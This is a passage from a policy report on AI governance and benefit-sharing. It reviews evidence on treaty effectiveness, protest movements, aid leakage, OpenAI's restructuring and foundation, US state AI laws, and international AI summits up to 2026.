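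But a z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Among 150 countries there are 11,175 pairs that could trade, so researchers can often detect even a small effect of a trade treaty. An environmental treaty may have an equally large effect that researchers can't distinguish from chance with less data. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties may have been studied too little to show a benefit. The 53 treaties are also a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of the world's 250,000 or more.

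Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the team planned to test enforcement before seeing the results. But the evidence is too thin for such a firm conclusion, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had any enforcement, and both were environmental.

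Treaties with fewer members also tended to do better. Researchers found larger effects when they measured from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier suggests that the negotiations themselves, with their meetings and news coverage, may change governments' behaviour more than the law does. Another possibility is that governments start negotiating when they already intend to change.

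### When compliance is easy

Some legal scholars in the early 1990s were more optimistic because they noticed that states mostly kept their treaties, even though few treaties punished violators. They thought violations usually came from unclear wording or a lack of money and staff, so discussion and practical help would work better than punishment.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments may choose treaties that are easy to keep. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting mistakes. An orchestra that rarely rehearses can still make few mistakes if it plays easy pieces.

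They therefore asked how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, and called this the treaty's "depth of cooperation". A country that already planned to cut its emissions by 10% may comply perfectly with a treaty requiring 12%, but the treaty has added only two percentage points.

Deeper treaties need heavier penalties because they make cheating more profitable. Suppose each member gains $B$ a year from a treaty, and one could gain an extra $D$ by cheating for a year. The others respond by suspending the treaty for $T$ years. Cheating does not pay if

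$$D \le B\,(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^T)$$

where $\delta$ is the value today of a dollar next year. If $\delta$ is 0.95 and the treaty is worth $10 million a year, a two-year suspension deters a country that could gain up to about $18.5 million by cheating. A permanent one deters gains of up to $190 million. In Downs and colleagues' own example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

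The Cold War arms treaty SALT II, signed in 1979, limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, close to what both sides already planned. Trade rules, by contrast, became stricter and easier to enforce at the same time. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it, and members authorised sanctions only once. When they founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers and made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

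One exception is START, the 1991 nuclear treaty, which required cuts of about 40% in warheads and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues respond that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its arsenal anyway, though this can't be tested. A shallow treaty can also be a useful start. The Montreal Protocol began with modest requirements, but its trade limits drew in members, who later tightened its deadlines.

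Hoffman and colleagues found that trade treaties worked even without enforcement clauses, which seems to contradict Downs and colleagues. But a country can retaliate against a trading partner by raising its own tariffs, whether or not the treaty provides for it. Countries can't retaliate in kind against a government that tortures its own citizens.

Compliance alone would be poor evidence that an AI treaty had worked. If companies already publish safety tests, a treaty requiring them to do so would be widely obeyed but change little. A limit on training more powerful models would require much more of the leading countries, and a country could gain enormously by secretly breaking it. Such a limit would need either a penalty that the United States and China both feared or a shared belief that winning the AI race would be dangerous for the winner too.

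### Why statistics can mislead about treaties

Simply comparing members with non-members can make a treaty look more effective than it is, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it may make some human rights treaties look less effective than they are. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010), in *Signaling, Domestic Politics and Non-Compliance*, modelled why a dictator would sign the UN Convention against Torture. By signing and then openly breaking it, he shows his opponents that he will do whatever it takes to stay in power. In the model, the governments that torture most are more likely to sign, so members could look worse than non-members even if the treaty caused no torture.

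Better monitoring can also make a treaty look harmful. ArcaMax's *After 50 years of global effort to abolish torture, much work remains* notes that reports of torture may rise because human rights workers have got better at detecting it. Suppose police torture 1,000 people a year and monitors learn of 100 cases. If torture falls to 600 people a year but monitors learn of a quarter of the cases, recorded cases rise to 150.

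In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss estimated how much stricter human rights monitors had become since the 1940s and adjusted their ratings accordingly. After this adjustment, countries that had ratified the torture convention treated people better on average than those that had not. This weakens the claim that human rights treaties do harm, though it doesn't prove that the convention caused the difference.

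An AI treaty would probably face the same problem. If it required companies to report accidents, the number of known accidents would rise at first even if AI was becoming safer.

### Mass movements and the 3.5% rule

The best-known statistics on public campaigns come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

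Chenoweth also noticed that no government had survived a campaign that involved at least 3.5% of the population at its peak. Robson's *The '3.5% rule'* (2019) popularised this finding for the BBC, and Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) quotes an organiser who said it had become "kind of a golden rule" among activists. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people. The organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump claimed nearly seven million participants in October 2025, or about 2% of the population.

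Chenoweth is more cautious about the 3.5% rule than many activists. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) writes that the figure describes past movements and warns that reaching it without wider public support does not guarantee success. More than 6% of Bahrain's people joined an uprising that began in 2011, and it failed. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, although a Harvard Kennedy School summary states the opposite.

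Large crowds may be partly a result of success. People are more willing to join a protest when the government already looks weak, so the final crowd may be largest in countries where the government was about to fall anyway.

Movements have also succeeded less often in recent years. Harvard's Ash Center, which houses Chenoweth's research group, reports that about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have failed. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 at just under 34%. The two figures probably cover different movements, but both indicate a success rate well below the earlier 53%.

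None of these campaigns was about regulating a technology. Asking a government for a new law threatens it less than demanding that it resign, so a campaign on AI might succeed with far fewer people, as the HIV campaign did. But mass movements often win when soldiers and officials stop obeying orders, and protesters in Nairobi have no comparable way to disrupt an AI company in California.

The Tea Party, an American conservative movement, provides better evidence on ordinary lawmaking. It held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009, and rain kept people at home in some places. Since rain has nothing to do with politics, Andreas Madestam and colleagues used it to separate the effect of the rallies from that of local opinion. They found in *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013) that larger rallies led to more Republican votes in 2010 and more conservative voting by members of Congress.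 Protests involving far fewer than 3.5% of the public can therefore change what elected politicians do, at least when those politicians have reason to fear the next election.

### Whose wishes American policy follows

Most people could favour AI regulation without getting it. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among roughly the richest tenth, noted the positions of 43 powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

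Gilens and Page found that middle-income support had almost no effect on policy once they took account of the views of affluent people and interest groups, although it did predict policy when considered alone. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that only a fifth of affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four-fifths favoured. Business groups had more influence than groups with a mass membership.

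Critics re-examined the same data. J. Alexander Branham and colleagues found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. Omar Bashir used simulations in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) to show that Gilens and Page's method could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. The two groups' opinions are so similar that it is hard to tell with this method which group politicians are following.

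Gilens and Page could reply that counting majorities treats narrow and wide disagreements alike. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens found that when support among affluent and middle-income Americans differed by more than ten points, policy followed the affluent and hardly responded to the middle-income group. The data support the claim that the affluent have more influence, but not the popular claim that ordinary Americans have none.

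The "affluent" in this research are mostly managers, doctors and other professionals, not billionaires. They might want the same AI rules as everyone else and still lose to the industry, so the results for interest groups are more relevant here than those for income. The status quo also has an advantage, which helps companies that oppose new rules for AI. Even changes that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time.

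### How much aid ends up offshore

A successful campaign or treaty might bring money to poor countries without it reaching poor people. Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and Bob Rijkers measured one form of this capture in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (2022). They studied 22 countries that depended heavily on World Bank aid between 1990 and 2010, and compared the timing of the Bank's payments with changes in foreign bank deposits. The deposit figures show which countries the account holders come from, but not who they are.

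When a country received aid worth 1% of its GDP in a quarter, its deposits in havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands grew by about 3.4% more than those of countries that received none. For a country with a GDP of $10 billion whose residents hold $220 million in havens, $100 million in aid would coincide with an extra $7.5 million in these accounts. That is a leakage of 7.5%, the study's average.

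The result held when Andersen and colleagues allowed for wars and financial crises, which could have brought in aid and driven private money abroad at the same time. It also held when they used only the payments predicted from earlier World Bank commitments. Deposits in countries without strong bank secrecy did not rise, which would be odd if the money were ordinary business income.

Leakage of aid was about 15% in the seven most aid-dependent countries and about 4% in a wider group of 46. The researchers could not trace any money from an aid project to an official's account, and some of it may have been contractors' legitimate profits. The true loss could also be larger, because the figures leave out money that officials spent on houses or kept at home.

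### Who gets welfare payments in Indonesian villages

*Does Elite Capture Matter?* (2019), a study of Indonesian welfare programmes by Vivi Alatas and colleagues, found much smaller losses. When the government expanded a cash scheme for poor families, the researchers helped it vary how villages chose recipients. Some villages used a statistical score based on each family's possessions. Others chose recipients at meetings, which were randomly assigned to be open to all residents or only to local leaders. The researchers found little sign that leaders' relatives did better where leaders decided alone, as would be expected if leaders were favouring them.

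They also surveyed existing programmes, including cash payments, health insurance and subsidised rice. Relatives of people in official positions were more likely than equally poor neighbours to benefit from some of these programmes, but informal leaders and their families were not. Ending this favouritism completely would have increased the welfare gains from the programmes by less than 1%. A village has few official families, and many of them are not much richer than their neighbours, so a payment to one of them wastes less than a payment to a minister.

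Part of a public benefit can go missing before it reaches the people entitled to it. *Corruption and the Costs of Redistribution* (Olken, 2006) compared official records of Indonesia's subsidised rice with what households said they had received, and found that at least 18% of the rice had disappeared. *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment* (Banerjee et al., 2018) reports that sending eligible families cards with information about their entitlement raised the subsidy they received by 26%.

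### Paying governments or paying people

The figures of 7.5% and less than 1% measure different losses. Andersen and colleagues estimated how much of the money a government receives leaves the country, while Alatas and colleagues estimated how much harm local favouritism does when a programme hands out benefits. A fund that pays governments risks both losses, but one that pays people directly avoids much of the first.

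Leakage also depends on the size of the payments. A fund large enough to make up for wages lost to AI might give a poor country 5% of its GDP each year, well above the level at which the World Bank's payments began to show substantial leakage. If 15% of a $500 million payment leaked instead of 7.5%, another $37.5 million would be lost. A fund could reduce this risk by paying suppliers for finished work, as the Multilateral Fund does for factories, instead of sending money to a treasury.

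If everyone received an equal payment, as in a global dividend, officials would also no longer decide who deserves help. They could still invent recipients or take a cut, but someone who knows she should receive $20 a month will notice if only $15 arrives. She is less likely to notice that a ministry overpaid for a data centre.

But people who each receive $20 cannot easily pool the money to build a power line or train doctors to use AI, as a government can. Direct payments also need a reliable register of the population and a way to reach people without bank accounts or phones. In most countries the government keeps that register and licenses the companies that transfer the money, so it could still exclude its opponents or stop the payments.

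## Public pressure on AI companies

A fund that pays people in poor countries needs a source of money, and most of the income from advanced AI goes first to the companies that sell it. Several of those companies promised early on that their technology would benefit everyone. Campaigners have tried hardest to hold OpenAI to its promise, because it started as a charity and charities have legal duties that ordinary companies don't.

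### Promises to benefit everyone

In January 2017 AI researchers and executives met at Asilomar, California, and drew up 23 principles. Under one of them, the shared benefit principle, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", but it did not specify who would have to share what. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected comments on the principle. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, thought the point was to tell whoever first built very powerful AI that it did not belong to them, and to say so before anyone knew who that would be. John Havens, of the engineers' association IEEE, wanted to add that people should benefit regardless of what they could afford. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, worried that trying to benefit as many people as possible could justify harming a few.

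OpenAI opened in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It wrote in its 2016 tax filing, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it wanted the benefits of AI to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In the charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that unduly concentrate power, and wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". But the charter contained no rule for dividing the income from AGI.

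### How the profit cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI had decided it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It set up a company in which investors and employees could own stakes, but capped their returns and assigned everything above the caps to its nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

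OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used at the time. If that stake returned $4 billion, the nonprofit would get the $3 billion above the cap, but it would get nothing from a return of $400 million. The nonprofit would therefore share in the income only after an enormous success. OpenAI expected one, and wrote that it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

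Later investors negotiated their own caps. Altman said in 2021 that these were down to single-digit multiples of the investment, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum. With a cap of eight times the investment, a $10 million stake could return at most $80 million. But OpenAI could also loosen the caps. The Economist reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a cap of 100 times into more than 600 times within ten years.

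In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run the company without the employees or Microsoft's computers.

### The fight over the restructuring

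In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. Investors would get ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit would also get shares, but under the original proposal it would no longer oversee the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

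OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than it had foreseen in 2019 and that investors providing such large sums wanted ordinary shares. One investor, Japan's SoftBank, could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Altman added that a cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when several were competing. This is reasonable, since competition usually holds profits down. But investors would have had little reason to care about removing the caps unless they saw a fair chance of reaching them.

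On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month former OpenAI employees, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others asked California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable mission. By then it had already conceded part of what they wanted, announcing on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control but that the profit caps would still be removed.

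The petitioners could not block the plan themselves, but the attorneys general could challenge it in court. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and both states' attorneys general make sure charities use their assets for their stated purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta with the change of plan. The source is her own office's statement, but *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), by OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, also attributes several changes to talks with the two offices.

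OpenAI pushed back while the states were deciding. Its executives reportedly considered moving the company out of California, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Finalizes Restructuring With Nonprofit In Control, State AG OKs It*. Its lawyers also subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was involved in their campaign. Answering a subpoena is expensive for a group with a few employees, even if it has nothing to hide.

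Both states accepted a revised plan in October 2025:

| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit's board | A company board that the nonprofit does not oversee | The nonprofit, which appoints and removes the company's directors |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| The nonprofit's income | Everything above the caps | An unspecified number of shares | About 26% of the shares, with rights to more |

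### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion after the settlement. Microsoft's were worth about $135 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The foundation will receive more shares if the company's value rises far enough.

Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. (OpenAI has not published the real figure.) If the company paid out $1.25 trillion, the foundation would have received $250 billion under the caps, while its 26% share would give it $325 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4 trillion under the caps, while its share would give it only $1.3 trillion. The foundation would receive the same amount under both arrangements if the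 payout were about $1.35 trillion.

So the change leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI does moderately well, and much worse off if OpenAI takes in a large part of the world's income. The cap was meant for that second outcome, in which other countries would most need a share. OpenAI could reply that without the change it would never have raised enough money to get there. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $122 billion in March 2026. But that does not prove the caps had to be removed entirely, since OpenAI might have raised enough with looser ones.

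### How much control it kept

The foundation has considerable formal power. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it retains control of OpenAI. According to State AG Report, OpenAI's directors must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests, and the company must notify the attorneys general before any major change in its governance. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a product's release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

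Critics doubt that the foundation will use these powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. At the time of the settlement, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's. OpenAI had a year to find at least two foundation directors who were not also on the company's board. Experts and advocates interviewed for San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* saw many ways the company could end up making the decisions. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, to its board.

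A foundation can control a large company, and some people compare OpenAI with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Danish foundation owns only about a quarter of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about three-quarters of the votes. OpenAI's foundation has a similar legal advantage, but in 2023 its board could not enforce a decision that employees and Microsoft opposed. Employees now own uncapped shares, so they have even more to lose if the board puts other people's interests ahead of profit.

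The settlement also deals with safety far more than with distribution. The foundation could block a dangerous model. It could in principle also appoint directors who would cut prices in poor countries, but the deal doesn't require this. People in Kenya are among the beneficiaries of OpenAI's mission, but the officials who look after their interests answer to voters in California and Delaware.

The attorneys general could get this far only because OpenAI had begun as a charity. Google, Meta and Musk's xAI were founded as ordinary companies, so a petition to protect charitable assets would have no legal force against them.

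### What the foundation has spent

OpenAI's nonprofit shrank after most of its staff moved to the new company in 2019. Beaty (2026) found in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million.

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Its shares and share rights were worth $167 billion at the end of that year, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the tax filing. The grants came to about 0.025% of those assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year, which here would have been more than $8 billion, but the rule does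 not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it has a different legal status.

The 2025 comparison is harsh because the foundation had owned its shares for only two months and cannot easily sell shares in a private company. Its spending then rose quickly. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year for medical research, jobs, AI safety and community programmes. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

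OpenAI has also committed $25 billion through the foundation, but without setting a date. In the same restructuring, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported. The purchase is not an alternative to the gift, but Microsoft has a contract for it, whereas nobody in the world's poorer countries can demand any part of the $25 billion.

Where the money goes matters as much as the amount. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 community organisations, all in the United States, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). Its other projects, including AI forecasts for small farmers and research on diseases, have a wider reach, and a cure for Alzheimer's would help patients everywhere if they could afford it. Even so, a board in California chooses which projects to fund.

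### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it money, then sued it in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring. His lawyer said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct with a hasty deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk, who had started a rival AI company in 2023, was trying to sabotage a competitor.

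In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said that he had understood the extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury thought he should have known earlier. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had acted lawfully, as The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains. Musk announced an appeal.

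### Delay or a share of the benefits

Most of the largest AI campaigns have demanded safety or delay. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the Asilomar meeting, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading developers did not pause. In October 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building them. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, including Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

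The condition about public support is a demand for control, because it would give the public a say in whether companies may go ahead. But the statement did not set out who would own superintelligence afterwards or who would receive the income. A ban might help the leading companies keep their lead if it stopped newcomers from catching up.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies addressed the pace of AI development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Employees have more leverage than most petitioners because a company cannot quickly replace hundreds of specialists, as Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 showed. But they are less likely to campaign for sharing the profits more widely, because many own shares in their companies. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of their shares to investors.

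People who wanted a share of the income did better when they had a legal claim. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the settlement covered only books with an American copyright registration, so it left out most writers in poorer countries, even if Anthropic had used their work in the same way.

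In October 2026 AI companies and their founders offered much larger sums. Anthropic promised 5% of the company to a fund for the public good, and Musk promised a share in his company SpaceX to every child in the United States. Together with the OpenAI Foundation's holdings, these gifts could total almost $300 billion, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). The companies suggested that the money could offset inequality caused by AI. Fear of a public backlash may have encouraged the pledges, though generosity and a desire for good publicity could explain them just as well. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation had published few detailed plans, and Musk's gift excluded children in every other country.

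### Who people expect to gain

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether the growing use of AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally. Only 24% expected to benefit, while 43% expected harm and the rest were unsure. Pew asked 1,013 AI experts the same question, and 76% expected to benefit.

Opinion is more favourable in several middle-income countries. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. However, Ipsos interviews people online, so in Indonesia it mostly reaches city dwellers who are richer and better educated than average, and who are the most likely to gain from AI.

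The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 US adults just before it published its 2025 statement. Almost two-thirds thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation. The institute was campaigning for these positions, and few people would object to requiring proof of safety. Pew's neutrally worded questions are a better guide to what people expect, but they do not measure what people would give up for a different outcome. None of the three polls included a question about who should receive the income from AI.

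### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies have reason to fear that voters will turn this worry into laws. OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total but still a small sum for a company of its size. Election spending is far larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own political groups.

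AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. This gives voters a choice on safety, but both sides get large sums from owners of AI companies. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, money has the most influence when voters know little about a policy. Few voters follow the details of AI law. A candidate who wanted to tax AI companies for the benefit of other countries would have trouble finding a donor on either side.

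Companies also asked the federal government to override state laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow them down. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. In December, President Trump revived the idea and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate vote shows that the industry can lose, especially when both Republican and Democratic states want to keep their powers.

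### State laws and the White House accord

California passed the first American law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Meta and others opposed it. In September 2025 he signed a narrower one, known as SB 53. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who warn of such risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies.

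New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the state finished amending it in 2026. It takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. The legislature had approved fines of up to $30 million, but Hochul negotiated the maximum down to $3 million.

These laws shift a little control from companies to the public. A company that must publish its safety rules will find it harder to break them unnoticed, and its employees can speak out with less risk. But companies still write most of the rules themselves. The laws also give people abroad some protection, because companies usually run the same model everywhere.

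SB 53 also makes a modest attempt to widen access by calling for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers and others cheaper use of AI chips. The cluster depends on state budget funding, and its main users would be in California. Neither state's law requires companies to share any of their income.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the risks. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

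Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models' parameters from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not tell.

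The auditor could make the 2026 accord more useful than the earlier commitments if companies publish its findings. Even then, the auditor would mainly check how well companies manage danger. The accord does not require companies to supply poorer countries or pay them anything, and a company can stop the audits without breaking the law.

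## International agreements on AI since 2023

Companies can withdraw from a voluntary accord, but governments could turn the same promises into law or a treaty. Since 2023, governments have adopted more than a dozen joint texts on AI, almost all of them also voluntary. Most concern safety, and those that concern benefits seldom specify who must pay.

### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreeing to study the risks of frontier models together. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but did not require it.

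Three more summits followed:

| Summit | Who agreed | On safety | On benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joint study of frontier risks | General support for developing countries |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, and separately 16 companies | Companies set their own risk limits and promise to respect them | General support for inclusive AI |
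| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, without the United States or Britain | A general wish for safe and trustworthy AI | A platform for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | A voluntary collection of testing tools | A voluntary charter on access |

At the Seoul summit, companies made the most specific promise, saying they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit. However, each company chose its own limit and judged whether its models exceeded it.

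The French hosts of the Paris summit put more weight on access and less on danger. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) lists China among the signatories of the summit's statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain complained instead that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security.

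The Paris summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (reproduced by EIN Presswire, 2025), announced a platform to support open data, models and computing power for public purposes. France, several foundations and a few companies promised about $400 million to the resulting organisation, Current AI.

The United States signed again in New Delhi, where the declaration required little of its signatories. According to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*, they only took note of the charter on access and described it as voluntary and non-binding. The summit also attracted more than $250 billion in investment commitments for AI infrastructure. Investors expect a return on that money, so it will go where customers can pay.

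### The United Nations

Every country has a vote in the UN General Assembly, whereas a host government chooses whom to invite to a summit. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries belonged to none.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China drafted the second, on helping developing countries build the capacity to use it. Both called for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. Neither was binding or came with a budget.

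In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and hold regular talks on AI governance. They also asked Secretary-General António Guterres to propose ways to fund AI capacity in developing countries through voluntary contributions.

The United Nations' Independent Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The panel assesses evidence but cannot inspect companies or give governments orders. Even so, the United States called it an overreach and voted against appointing its members in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 countries voted in favour.

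Participants in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, had the panel's preliminary findings to consider. GDN Online reports that the organisers did not intend to produce a treaty and planned a second meeting in New York in 2027. Guterres wanted future rules to guarantee developing countries access to AI, according to the United Nations, but governments made no such guarantee.

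Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He probably meant specialised talks, since all of them could have spoken on the 2024 resolutions.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, went further than the UN in one respect when it opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must make sure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But they may exempt national security, no court can penalise them under the treaty, and it does not require rich members to share technology or money.

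### What Washington and Beijing offer

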